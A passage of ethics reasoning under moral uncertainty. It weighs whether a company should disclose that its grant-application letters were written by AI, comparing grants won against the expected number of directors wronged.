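If the company acted only on the account it found most likely, the one in the first row, it would underestimate the risk. More than half of the 28% comes from the Kantian row, because the quiet policy hides the method from the director.

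Suppose that among 100 directors the company would win 24 grants with the quiet policy and 20 with the careful one. By being careful, it gives up £400,000 but lowers the expected number of directors it wrongs from 28 to about 8. This calculation assumes a wrong is equally serious on every account, which is doubtful. A Kantian might refuse to weigh wrongs against grants, but she would still choose the careful policy.

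Disclosure might lose the company many more grants. If the careful policy won only 5, the company might decide it could not afford to be so open. It should first find out why approvals fell. Some directors may simply dislike letters written by AI, which is weak evidence about whether the quiet letter wronged them. But if they refused because disclosure made them read the arguments more critically, the quiet letter's success had depended on their not knowing how the company chose it. The company should then think it more likely that the quiet policy wrongs people, and treat the lost grants as a reason to disclose.
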